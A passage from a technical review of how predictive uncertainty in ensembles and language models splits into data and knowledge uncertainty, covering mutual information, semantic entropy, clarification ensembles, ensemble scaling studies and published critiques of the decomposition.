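Total uncertainty also detects every English–Russian shift better than MI does, the reverse of the usual result in translation. This fits the copying explanation, since the English–German examples include confident copies of French and shuffled English, while the English–Russian examples are attempts at Russian. But the ensemble may have been a poor test of disagreement. MI, RMI and EPKL scores are identical to two decimals on all eight shifts, as one would expect if the members barely disagreed, perhaps because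 all five started from the same pretrained weights.

A density score also depends on choices that are hard to make in advance. On transcripts, the English–Russian distance scored 86% when it was averaged over tokens in the encoder's last layer, but 13% when it used the maximum over tokens and an average over all layers. A second version, which reduces the number of dimensions and then fits the Gaussian more robustly, raised the score on transcripts to 100% but lowered the score on shuffled English in the German system from 100% to 83%.

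Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, improved the distance by subtracting a second one, measured from a Gaussian fitted to a broad collection of text:

relative distance = MD from the training data − MD from general text

This removes what makes a sentence unusual in general and keeps what makes it unlike the training data. In their English–French system, the relative distance raised the ROC-AUC from 66.8% to 94.3% on Reddit comments and from 70.4% to 84.0% on medical text. Its ROC-AUC was only 38.9% on legal text, which shares more of its words with the training data than the other test sets do. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which covers uncertainty methods for language models, includes both distances.

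### What a distance cannot replace

A distance measures whether an input is unfamiliar, not whether the model is uncertain about the output. Ren and colleagues' relative distance scored 79.8% on an ordinary news test set, although the model translated it well (BLEU 39.9). An operator who sent every flagged sentence to a human would waste effort on good translations. Ren and colleagues recommend combining the distance with the output's probability, which they found selected good outputs much better than probability alone when the inputs had shifted.

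That combination provides two useful signals, but it does not separate total uncertainty into data and knowledge uncertainty. The distance is not in nats and is not part of total uncertainty, so subtracting it from the total would not leave data uncertainty. It is also a single score for the whole input, while MI and RMI can identify the word on which an ensemble's members disagree.

Distance from the training data is also a poor guide to what a model still needs to learn. In Depeweg and colleagues' experiment with a simulated agent, a density score would have been highest in the corner with the least training data, while mutual information was highest at the edge that was hard to learn. The split was originally meant for choosing new training examples, and for that purpose disagreement provides information that density does not.

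### Successors for language models

Recent work applies distillation to large language models, but papers differ on what the student should keep. Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, stay closest to the original method. They compare students with ordinary outputs to students with Dirichlet outputs, and report that the students can match their teachers' accuracy and uncertainty estimates in a single pass. They test on classification tasks, so they avoid having to add up uncertainty along a sequence.

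*Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to produce several lines of reasoning in one pass and adds a small module that estimates confidence. The paper evaluates this method mainly by calibration and likelihood, which measure whether the confidence is right overall but don't separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty.

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a small network on repeated answers from one language model. The network reads the hidden state of a prompt and predicts how the answers will vary in meaning. If the language model has confidently learned something false, it will give the same answer each time, so the network learns to predict low uncertainty. Because its training includes only one language model, the network cannot learn how much different models would disagree.

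*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) still measures disagreement among several models, so it does not rely on a single one. It uses a family of small draft models in place of the many versions of the large model that could have fitted the training data. This takes far less compute than running several large models, but it works only if the small models disagree about the same things that large ones would.

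## Does the split carry over to large language models?

The split between data and knowledge uncertainty also applies to large language models, but it is harder to estimate for them, and disagreement between models reveals only a small part of what they have not learned. Several methods can detect wrong answers or ambiguous questions. It is still an open question whether knowledge uncertainty is better than total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar prompts.

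The main obstacle is that a deployed language model is normally a single checkpoint (one saved set of weights). With only one member, the predictive posterior is that member's own prediction, so total uncertainty equals data uncertainty and MI is zero for every prompt. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, point out that MI is zero because one set of weights can't express knowledge uncertainty, not because the model has none.

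### How much error can disagreement reveal?

Some research groups have trained the same language model several times with different random seeds and published the results. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses these ensembles to estimate how much of a model's error can be detected from disagreement between the models.

A language model's loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token. Part of the loss comes from the randomness of text, and no model can remove it. The rest is reducible loss, which a better model would avoid. For a well-calibrated model, the analysis treats reducible loss as the true amount of knowledge uncertainty. In a calibration check on 45 public models, a simple two-parameter correction to the predictions reduced the loss by less than 0.05%, and more flexible corrections reduced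 it by less than 0.34%, although small gains can't rule out errors that the corrections missed.

An ensemble divides the reducible loss into two parts. The spread is the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction. The hidden error is whatever reducible loss the pooled prediction still has. With E for the randomness of the text,

average loss − E = spread + hidden error

To pool the predictions, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mainly use a geometric average, which multiplies the M members' probabilities for each token, takes the M-th root and rescales the results to sum to one. If p_G is this pooled prediction, then

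spread = (1/M) Σ KL(p_G ‖ pₘ)

The spread has the same formula as RMI, but with a geometric average in place of the ordinary one, and it usually gives similar values. If one model gives "Kommst" a probability of 90% and "Kommen" 10%, and another gives each 50%, the spread is 0.11 nats, MI is 0.10 and RMI is 0.12.

The table below shows what the spread misses. It assumes that the correct probabilities are 50/50, and all losses are in nats.

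| Model A | Model B | Average reducible loss | Spread | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

(Rounding accounts for the odd hundredth.)

The models in the top and bottom rows are equally wrong on average. Their disagreement reveals all of the error when they err in opposite directions, but none of it when they make the same mistake.

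### Disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured spread in 72 ensembles of public models, using web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. Some ensembles differed only in random seed, and others paired similar models from different releases. The largest had 671 billion parameters per member. The team also trained its own small models, which predict text one byte at a time.

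In each family of models, the spread fell roughly in proportion to N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and a larger γ means a faster fall. A second power law was fitted to the hidden error.

| Family | Difference between members | Parameters per member | Exponent for spread | Exponent for hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Seed | 70–405 million | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | Seed | 76 million–1.3 billion | 0.162 | 0.240 |
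| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | Seed | 191 million–1.3 billion | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Delphi | Seed | 447 million–9.7 billion | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | Model generation | 0.5–15 billion | 0.118 | 0.276 |

With these exponents, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the spread by 24% to 37% and the hidden error by 42% to 53%. Disagreement therefore shrinks as models grow, but it reflects a growing share of the remaining error. The exact values depend on which models are included. For example, adding the two smallest Pythia sizes lowers that family's spread exponent from 0.200 to 0.138.

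Even in the larger models, the spread misses most of the reducible loss. For Delphi, it was 9.3% of that loss at 447 million parameters and 14.4% at 9.7 billion. These shares depend on E, which is not known exactly. Both use the highest value of E that the researchers considered plausible, and the lowest would reduce the 14.4% to about 9%. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives central estimates of 17% to 33% for the five public families. An operator who took low disagreement as a sign that the model knew the answer would therefore often be wrong.

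In the byte-level models, more training data changed the spread surprisingly little after about 25 bytes per parameter. For three pairs of Qwen models, disagreement fell sharply over the first few tokens of context, then only slightly as the context grew to 32,768 tokens.

As models grew, their disagreement fell faster on easy tokens than on hard ones, so hard tokens account for a larger share of it in larger models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a token's difficulty by the entropy of a separate model's prediction. The image results were similar, in that models disagreed mostly about images on which each was already uncertain.

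### Can disagreement locate the gaps in a model's knowledge?

Even if the ensemble's spread accounts for only a small share of the error, it could still be useful if it were larger where the error is larger. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. At each of 1,280 positions in recent web text, they measured the KL divergence from the stronger model's prediction to each ensemble member's. They then fitted a straight line to predict the average divergence from either one member's entropy or the ensemble's spread.

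The table gives R², the share of the variation that each score explains, for the largest ensemble they tested in each family.

| Family | Entropy of one model | Spread of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Delphi | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Spread was a better predictor than the entropy of one model in all four families at these sizes. That entropy is a substitute for total uncertainty that takes little compute, so the result is good evidence that knowledge uncertainty measures something different in language models. In the byte-level models, however, entropy did better at every size.

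The stronger model also makes mistakes. For the Qwen pairs, that model was Qwen2.5-72B, which belongs to the same family as one of the members and may share some of its errors. Spread can't detect shared errors, so spread may look more accurate in this test than it would against the true probabilities.

### Ensembles that share most of their training

Training several language models would be easier to justify if the ensemble also predicted text better than one larger model. It does so when its spread exceeds the improvement from the larger model's extra size. As models grow, that improvement shrinks faster than the spread, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles will do better beyond some scale. But most of the ensembles they tested on web text had a higher loss than a larger model with the same parameter or compute budget.

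A cheaper method trains one model part of the way, then makes copies and finishes training each one separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their byte-level models, giving each copy the remaining data in a different order. If f is the fraction of training that the copies share, then compared with independently trained models,

share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × f^0.445

Sharing the first tenth of training removes about 31% of the spread, and sharing the first half removes 63%. Extrapolating the formula to a shared 90% gives a loss of 82%. Most of the spread therefore comes from early training, and copies of an existing language model always share that part.

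This is a problem for LoRA ensembles, one of the most practical kinds of ensemble. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by freezing its weights and training small additional matrices, called an adapter. A LoRA ensemble trains several adapters on one model, so it needs little extra memory. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added adapters to models that had completed 62.5% of their training. The spread was two to four times smaller than when they continued training all the weights from the same point. By the formula above, this is roughly 8% to 15% of the spread of independently trained models. Larger adapters increased the spread, but even very large ones produced less than half the spread of full training from that point.

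They also tried rewarding the members for disagreeing. This increased the spread but made each member's predictions worse, which largely cancelled the gain for the ensemble.

An ensemble with a smaller spread isn't necessarily a worse detector. ROC-AUC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Malinin and Gales's ensemble from a single training run detected shifts almost as well as a regular ensemble, except on foreign text. A LoRA ensemble might also rank many inputs well but miss errors that come from the pretrained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread of a LoRA ensemble but didn't test how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

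### Estimating knowledge uncertainty from one set of weights

Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, avoid the ensemble altogether. They write that MI has no tractable estimator for models on this scale, so they estimate how much a prediction would vary if the weights were slightly different. Suppose every weight varies independently with variance σ². For small changes, the variance of the probability p that the model gives to a token is approximately

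Var(p) ≈ σ² × ‖∇p‖²

Here ∇p is the gradient of p with respect to all the weights, and ‖∇p‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The constant σ² doesn't affect the ranking, so they use ‖∇p‖² as the measure of knowledge uncertainty.

One study applied the split to the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer. It tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on a set of school mathematics problems and a set of logic puzzles. Classifiers were trained to predict whether the final answer was correct from how the uncertainty changed over the course of the reasoning. Those that used only data uncertainty reached a ROC-AUC of up to 78%, and those that used only knowledge uncertainty scored slightly lower. The best result with all the features combined was 80.7%, on the mathematics problems. For some models, the score on the logic puzzles was close to 50%.

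The gradient measure has a weakness when the model is confident. With two possible tokens, ∇p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between their logits. If the gradient of that difference stays the same, raising p from 50% to 99% makes the measure about 640 times smaller. Confident mistakes will therefore usually get low scores for both data and knowledge uncertainty. The measure also considers only small changes around one trained model, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments suggest that such changes capture little of the variation among independently trained models.

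### Entropy over meanings

In question answering, the ordinary entropy of an output also includes uncertainty about wording. "Pretoria" and "It is Pretoria" are different token sequences with the same meaning, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer can still have high entropy.

Semantic entropy solves this by grouping answers before measuring uncertainty. As *CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the system samples several answers to the same question and groups two together if each implies the other. It then adds up the length-adjusted probabilities of the answers in each group and takes the entropy over the groups.

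Suppose a model answers "Pretoria" with probability 0.5, "It is Pretoria" with 0.3 and "Cape Town" with 0.2. The entropy over the three wordings is 1.03 nats. If we group the two answers that mean Pretoria, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50 nats. The difference of 0.53 nats is uncertainty about wording, which does not matter to someone who wants the name of the city.

Sun and colleagues tested semantic entropy and ordinary entropy as detectors of wrong answers to 200 trivia questions. The ROC-AUC, averaged over two language models, was 67% for semantic entropy and 48% for ordinary entropy, which is slightly worse than guessing.

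The result depends on how the system decides whether two answers mean the same thing. A rule that requires each answer to strictly imply the other would separate "Pretoria" from "Pretoria, where the president works" and raise the entropy. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) instead converts each answer into a vector and groups answers whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.

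Semantic entropy, like any entropy from a single model, does not separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. Separating them still requires varying something, such as the question or the model.

### Varying the question instead of the model

Hou and colleagues introduced input clarification ensembling in 2024. The method generates several clarified versions of a question, samples answers to each from a single language model and compares the answers.

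Azizi gives the example "What is the capital of South Africa?", which has three valid answers, one for each branch of government. Suppose the system generates one clarification for each branch, and the model always answers "Pretoria" to one, "Cape Town" to another and "Bloemfontein" to the third. The pooled answers have an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The entropy within each clarification is zero, so all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between clarifications.

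The arithmetic is the same as for an ensemble of models, but the labels are reversed:

| Part of the total | Ensemble of models | Clarified questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy within each model or clarification | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
| Disagreement between models or clarifications | Knowledge uncertainty | Data uncertainty |

The reversal makes sense for the South African example. The answers disagree because the question is ambiguous, and training the model further would not remove the ambiguity. If the answers still varied after the question was clarified, it would probably be because the model didn't know the answer. Because of the reversal, two studies that both report "epistemic uncertainty" for a language model may have measured different things.

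Vashurin and colleagues object to treating the entropy that remains after clarification as knowledge uncertainty. If the question is which side a fair coin will land on, no clarification short of the result removes the uncertainty. The method would therefore assign 0.69 nats of knowledge uncertainty to a model that gives each side a probability of 0.5, even though that prediction can't be improved. They conclude that the reversed labels are valid only if a fully clarified question has a single answer.

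The data uncertainty label can also be wrong. For factual questions, the clarifications in Azizi's method are rephrasings of the same question. If a model's answer to a clear question changes with the phrasing, the method counts this as data uncertainty, although the more natural explanation is that the model's knowledge is unreliable.

A model that gives the same false answer to every version of a question has no uncertainty of either kind. Azizi measured a related limit by building a set of plausible answers to each question from the model's own samples. If the correct answer never appears in the samples, no threshold can put it in the set. In tests with models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, the sets contained the reference answer 65% of the time on average. Ensembles have a similar limit, because disagreement between models can't reveal an error they share.

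### Splitting the uncertainty three ways

Vashurin and colleagues combine the two approaches by varying both the question and the model. Their method divides total uncertainty into three parts:

- **Specification uncertainty** is disagreement between clarified versions of the question for the same model. Asking the user what they meant would remove it.
- **Knowledge uncertainty** is disagreement between models after averaging each model's answers over the clarifications. Better training would reduce it.
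- **Residual data uncertainty** is the average entropy that remains for one model and one clarification. Neither action removes it, so the system can avoid the risk only by declining to answer.

Write p with subscripts z and m for the prediction of model m under clarification z. Let pₘ be that model's average over clarifications and p̄ the average over all the models. Then

H(p̄) = E[H(p_zm)] + E[KL(p_zm ‖ pₘ)] + E[KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)]

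where E is an average over clarifications and models. The terms are residual, specification and knowledge uncertainty, in that order. The standard split combines the residual and specification terms as data uncertainty.

The invented example below uses two models and two readings of the South African question, one about the seat of government and one about the seat of parliament. In every row, the pooled answers are half "Pretoria" and half "Cape Town", so total uncertainty is 0.69 nats.

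| Answers | Residual | Specification | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models answer "Pretoria" for government and "Cape Town" for parliament | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| One model always answers "Pretoria" and the other always answers "Cape Town" | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Both models choose at random, whatever the reading | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

The models in the bottom row have not learned the answer, but because they all fail in the same way, the method reports only residual data uncertainty. Adding the specification term doesn't fix this.

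Vashurin and colleagues tested the split on two kinds of underspecified question. They created the first kind by removing the key information from 1,000 text passages. For the second, they used 1,971 general-knowledge questions, 1,141 of them ambiguous. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote five clarifications for each input. The study used three ensembles: fine-tuned versions of a small Gemma model, fine-tuned versions of a larger one, and four models from different developers.

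Specification uncertainty identified the damaged passages with a ROC-AUC of 77% to 79% and the ambiguous questions with 60% to 67%. Total uncertainty without clarifications did almost as well on the damaged passages (73% to 78%) but no better than guessing on the ambiguous questions (49% to 50%). Specification uncertainty is therefore most useful when a question has several clear answers. How well it works depends on whether the model writing the clarifications produces the right interpretations.

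The same experiments compare total and knowledge uncertainty as detectors of wrong answers, using only inputs that were complete and unambiguous. These are the ROC-AUC percentages for the standard split, without clarifications:

| Ensemble | Questions | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Gemma | With passage | 76.9 | 76.7 | 66.3 |
| Smaller Gemma | General knowledge | 84.4 | 84.4 | 63.3 |
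| Larger Gemma | With passage | 78.1 | 78.0 | 53.3 |
| Larger Gemma | General knowledge | 83.6 | 83.6 | 69.7 |
| Four different models | With passage | 75.2 | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| Four different models | General knowledge | 76.9 | 75.1 | 57.8 |

Total uncertainty is better than knowledge uncertainty in all six comparisons, by 3 to 25 points, which agrees with the results for translation and speech recognition. Data uncertainty accounts for nearly all of total uncertainty's performance. The members of each Gemma ensemble share their pretraining, so low diversity may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the four different models also show a 19-point gap on general knowledge.

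### Comparing models from different developers

Models from different developers should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. Their vocabularies differ, which makes their token probabilities hard to compare, but grouping answers by meaning avoids this problem.

Sun and colleagues add the models' average semantic entropy to the average KL divergence from each model's distribution over meanings to the average of those distributions. With equal weights, this is exactly the standard split, with groups of answers in place of tokens. They tested the method on the 200 trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, then added Mistral-7B. The table gives the ROC-AUC percentages for detecting wrong answers.

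| Score | Two models | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy within models (data) | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| Disagreement between models (knowledge) | 66.1 | 71.6 |
| Sum of both (total) | 68.3 | 77.2 |

The total score is best in both cases, and adding a third model improves the disagreement score by more than five points. But a ROC-AUC from 200 questions has a standard error of about four points, so only the total score's lead with three models looks substantial. Hamidieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger comparison of models from five developers.

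This kind of disagreement describes the group of models, not the one an operator has deployed. If a strong model and two weak ones disagree on a difficult question, it may only be because the weak models are guessing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues similarly warn that when an ensemble's members are unequal, the average error no longer represents any one of them. Such an ensemble can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one.

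### Uncertainty in agents

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, often using search or other software tools. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents and reports its own tests with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps.

An agent's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid the agents' overconfidence late in a task. A system that checked only the average calibration could therefore miss the stage at which its confidence was least reliable.

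Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence at each step does not give accurate confidence for the whole task. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, it completes the task without error 60% of the time. If the steps are either all correct or all wrong because of an early misunderstanding, it succeeds 95% of the time. The step-by-step confidence is equally accurate in both cases. In Lin and colleagues' tests, errors at different steps tended to be related.

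This resembles the problem of adding up token-level MI along a sequence. Agents add a further difficulty because some of the uncertainty comes from outside the model. A search tool may return an outdated page, or a file may change during the task. Lin and colleagues note that the model can't estimate this part by introspection. An ensemble can't measure it either if every member receives the same faulty page and relies on it.

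A single confidence score is also a poor guide to what an agent should do next. An agent that is unsure what the user wants should ask, while one that lacks a fact should look it up. Separating specification uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty could in principle distinguish these cases, but Vashurin and colleagues tested their split on single questions, not on multi-step tasks.

### Do these measures detect unfamiliar prompts?

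None of the results above shows whether total or knowledge uncertainty better separates unfamiliar prompts from familiar ones in a large language model. Most of the experiments test error detection instead. Vashurin and colleagues do test OOD detection, but with image classifiers.

The most relevant new evidence comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, who measured disagreement on four kinds of specialised text: folk tunes in text notation, descriptions of molecules, records of chess games and formal proofs in the programming language Lean, with 32 passages of each. Disagreement was higher than on ordinary web text, in some cases several times higher, and still fell roughly as a power law with model size.

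A detector of unfamiliar text needs this, but higher averages don't show that it works. Computing a ROC-AUC would require scores for individual passages, and a comparison with total uncertainty would require the entropy of the same passages. Chess records and molecular formulas may also be less predictable than prose, and if so, total uncertainty would rise too.

The specialised text may have been in the models' training data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do not assume otherwise, and the chess games were played in 2013. Higher disagreement could mean that the models were trained on little text of this kind or that such text is hard for them to learn. This ambiguity matters more for language models than for the earlier translation systems, whose training data came from a known and limited set of sources.

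The closest comparison is still Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiment with five copies of mBART. MI was the better detector for English–German, and total uncertainty was better for English–Russian. The copies shared their pretrained weights, so the result may not apply to independently trained language models.

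## Does disagreement between models measure what they do not know?

Disagreement between models measures part of what they do not know. It misses mistakes that all the models share, and its standard measure, mutual information (MI), can be low even when the models know very little. Critics have objected to the split between data and knowledge uncertainty as a definition, as an estimate and as a detector of distribution shift. An objection to one use may not apply to the others. For example, a poor estimate can still detect shift if it ranks inputs correctly.

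### Is conflict the same as ignorance?

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) lists properties that a measure of knowledge uncertainty should have and shows that MI lacks some of them. One is that the measure should be highest when a learner knows nothing about the right probabilities, so that every value seems equally likely.

In two hypothetical ensembles of ten models, each model chooses between "Kommst" and "Kommen". In one ensemble, the models give "Kommst" evenly spaced probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. In the other, five models give "Kommst" a probability of 100% and five give "Kommen" a probability of 100%. Total uncertainty is 0.69 nats for both ensembles. MI is only 0.19 nats for the evenly spread ensemble, but 0.69 nats for the divided one, the highest possible value with two tokens.

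Wimmer and colleagues think this ordering is backwards, because the divided ensemble at least implies that the answer is certain to be one word or the other, while the evenly spread one rules out almost nothing. They conclude that MI measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Reverse mutual information (RMI) gives the same ordering with a larger gap, at 0.27 nats for the evenly spread ensemble and infinity for the divided one.

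The best reply is that MI measures how much the entropy would fall on average if we learned which model was right, which is narrower than ignorance. In the divided ensemble, learning this would remove all the uncertainty. In the evenly spread one, the right model might be the one that gives "Kommst" 45%, and nearly all the uncertainty would remain. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the numbers are mathematically correct but object to calling the result knowledge uncertainty.

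They also expect the measure to stay the same when all the predictions shift by the same amount, and MI does not. Two models that give "Kommst" 60% and 40% have an MI of 0.02 nats, but two that give it 95% and 75% have an MI of 0.04. This behaviour is easier to defend. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that with two classes and plenty of training data,

MI ≈ v / (2p(1 − p))

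where v is the variance of the predicted probability and p is the true probability. The same variance therefore counts for more when the answer is nearly certain. That seems reasonable, because the model at 75% thinks "Kommen" is five times as likely as the model at 95% does, whereas the models at 60% and 40% differ by a factor of only 1.5.

Another objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of data and knowledge uncertainty. A learner with no data should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum knowledge uncertainty. If the two maxima are equal, the estimate of data uncertainty must be zero, even when the outcome is random. This estimate should then rise towards its true value with more training.

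Wimmer and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They used an ensemble and a Laplace approximation, which draws sets of weights from a Gaussian distribution around one trained network. In three of the four combinations of dataset and method, the estimate of data uncertainty started high and fell as the training set grew. The estimate therefore included some knowledge uncertainty, which more training data removed.

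The thought experiments cast doubt on MI as a definition of ignorance, and the training experiments on the estimated split between data and knowledge uncertainty, but MI may still be useful for detecting distribution shift. When classifiers trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were given random polygons, total uncertainty rose under both the Laplace approximation and the ensemble. Nearly all of the increase was in knowledge uncertainty under the Laplace approximation, while under the ensemble it was divided between knowledge and data uncertainty.

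### Do the two parts carry separate information?

Separating data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty is pointless if the estimates of both rank every input in the same order. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested how far the two estimates overlap. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a range of uncertainty methods, using five random seeds for each. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, produce a spread of predictions to which the standard formula applies.

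For all twelve methods, the rank correlation between data uncertainty and MI over the test images was between 0.78 and 0.99. A value of 1 means that both put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and the models have had less chance to learn about them. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the models' knowledge uncertainty with how much human annotators disagreed about each image. The correlation was at most 0.45, although they measured knowledge uncertainty with a different decomposition for this test. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary classifier and a version of the Mahalanobis distance. But they had fitted that distance using corrupted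 images like those in the detection test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became stronger.

Part of the overlap may come from the way networks convert logits to probabilities. Suppose the logits of two models differ by the same amount on two images. On an ambiguous image, one model might give a class 62% and the other 38%, for an average entropy of 0.66 nats and an MI of 0.030. On a clear image, they might give 97% and 92%, for an average entropy of 0.20 and an MI of 0.006. The same difference in logits would then produce five times as much MI on the ambiguous image.

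The data-uncertainty estimates were also poor in absolute terms. Researchers usually test such estimates by comparing them with disagreement between human annotators. Almost every method had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement, even when Mucsányi and colleagues chose the best way of turning the method's predictions into a score. Ties in the human data make a perfect correlation of 1 impossible, but the differences between methods suggest room for improvement.

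These results are strong evidence against the split as an estimate for image classifiers, and they help explain why MI rarely beats total uncertainty on images. They do not carry over to translation. In Malinin and Gales's experiments, MI detected French far better than total uncertainty did, which could not have happened if data and knowledge uncertainty had ranked all the sentences in the same order.

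### Disagreement can disappear inside an average

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) describes how disagreement can shrink without the models learning anything. Suppose four models give "Kommst" probabilities of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Their MI is 0.37 nats. If we group them into two pairs, each with one model at 90% and one at 10%, and average the predictions within each pair, both pairs predict 50%, so the MI between the pairs is zero.

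The disagreement still exists, but it is now inside the pairs:

MI between all models = MI between groups + average MI within groups

As the groups get larger, their averages all approach the same predictive posterior, so the first term on the right goes to zero. An operator who treated each group as a single model would see almost no disagreement between the groups, however high the individual models' knowledge uncertainty was.

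Kirsch trained 24 small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in different ways, from 24 single models to two groups of twelve. The unfamiliar test images were SVHN's photographs of house numbers. As the groups grew, the MI between them fell on these photographs, and MI became worse at detecting them. The drop in detection performance was modest, but Kirsch considers it large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines.

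The same problem may affect ordinary ensembles, which would matter more because ensembles of ensembles are easy to avoid. Kirsch suggests that a wide neural network already behaves like an ensemble because its layers average over many internal units, so an ensemble of wide networks would also hide disagreement. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on MNIST, MI fell as the networks became wider, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy hardly changed.

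Yet detection of unfamiliar images slightly improved. Lower MI does not harm detection if MI also falls enough on familiar images. The improvement may not be general, since Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who had reported the fall in MI earlier, found that detection became significantly worse with width on CIFAR-10.

If wide networks hide disagreement, it should be possible to recover it. Kirsch searched one of the widest MNIST networks for ten subsets of its weights that each classified the training images well but differed as much as possible from one another. These ten smaller networks had nearly as much MI as ten separately trained networks of the full width. But their total uncertainty was a worse detector than the entropy of the original network. Similar experiments with large pretrained image models gave mixed results, and Kirsch says none of this proves the explanation.

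If disagreement shrinks as models grow, that is a fault only if the models' ignorance does not shrink with it. In the language models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied, disagreement fell with size, but the error that disagreement did not capture fell faster. The objection therefore mainly concerns the estimate. MI values from networks of different sizes are not comparable, and a low value from a large network may understate what the network has not learned.

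### Which uncertainty would more data remove?

Knowledge uncertainty is usually defined as the reducible part of total uncertainty, as in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that researchers use the term for several quantities, including the entropy of the model's parameters, the mutual information between parameters and predictions, and the fall in predictive entropy after unlimited new data. These three can differ widely, and only the last matches the definition directly.

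MI is an estimate of that eventual fall, and it can be far off. Suppose a learner has seen no flips of a coin and considers every probability of heads equally likely. Total uncertainty is 0.69 nats and MI is 0.19. The table gives the outcome for three coins, in nats.

| True chance of heads | MI before any flips | Entropy after unlimited flips | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 |
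| 90% | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.19 | 0 | 0.69 |

MI is the correct average reduction in entropy over all the coins that the learner considers possible, but the reduction for the actual coin can be very different, and even negative. After three heads in a row, for example, the same learner gives heads a probability of 80%, with an entropy of 0.50 nats. If the coin is fair, more flips will raise the entropy to 0.69 nats.

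Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same problem in simple models where they could calculate everything exactly. With few observations, MI was often a poor estimate of the eventual reduction, but the error disappeared as the data grew. They suggest that limited data also partly explains the strong correlations between estimates of data and knowledge uncertainty.

Their replacement begins with the decision that the prediction is for. Its loss function determines how to measure uncertainty: squared error leads to variance, and the negative log-probability of the outcome leads to entropy. The reducible part is then

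current uncertainty − expected uncertainty after unlimited new data

How much of a model's uncertainty is reducible depends on the learning method and on how the new data are collected. A translation system that is uncertain about articles on Kyoto might become more certain if trained on more such articles, but not if trained on more news, however much was added.

This is the most serious objection to the split as a definition. It shows that the split depends on future data as well as on the model and its inputs, and that MI does not equal the reducible part even when all of these are fixed. MI is still a legitimate estimate of the reducible part, though sometimes a bad one. Kirsch defends it on those grounds, arguing that MI captures how much uncertainty more data could remove, as long as training treats new data in an approximately Bayesian way.

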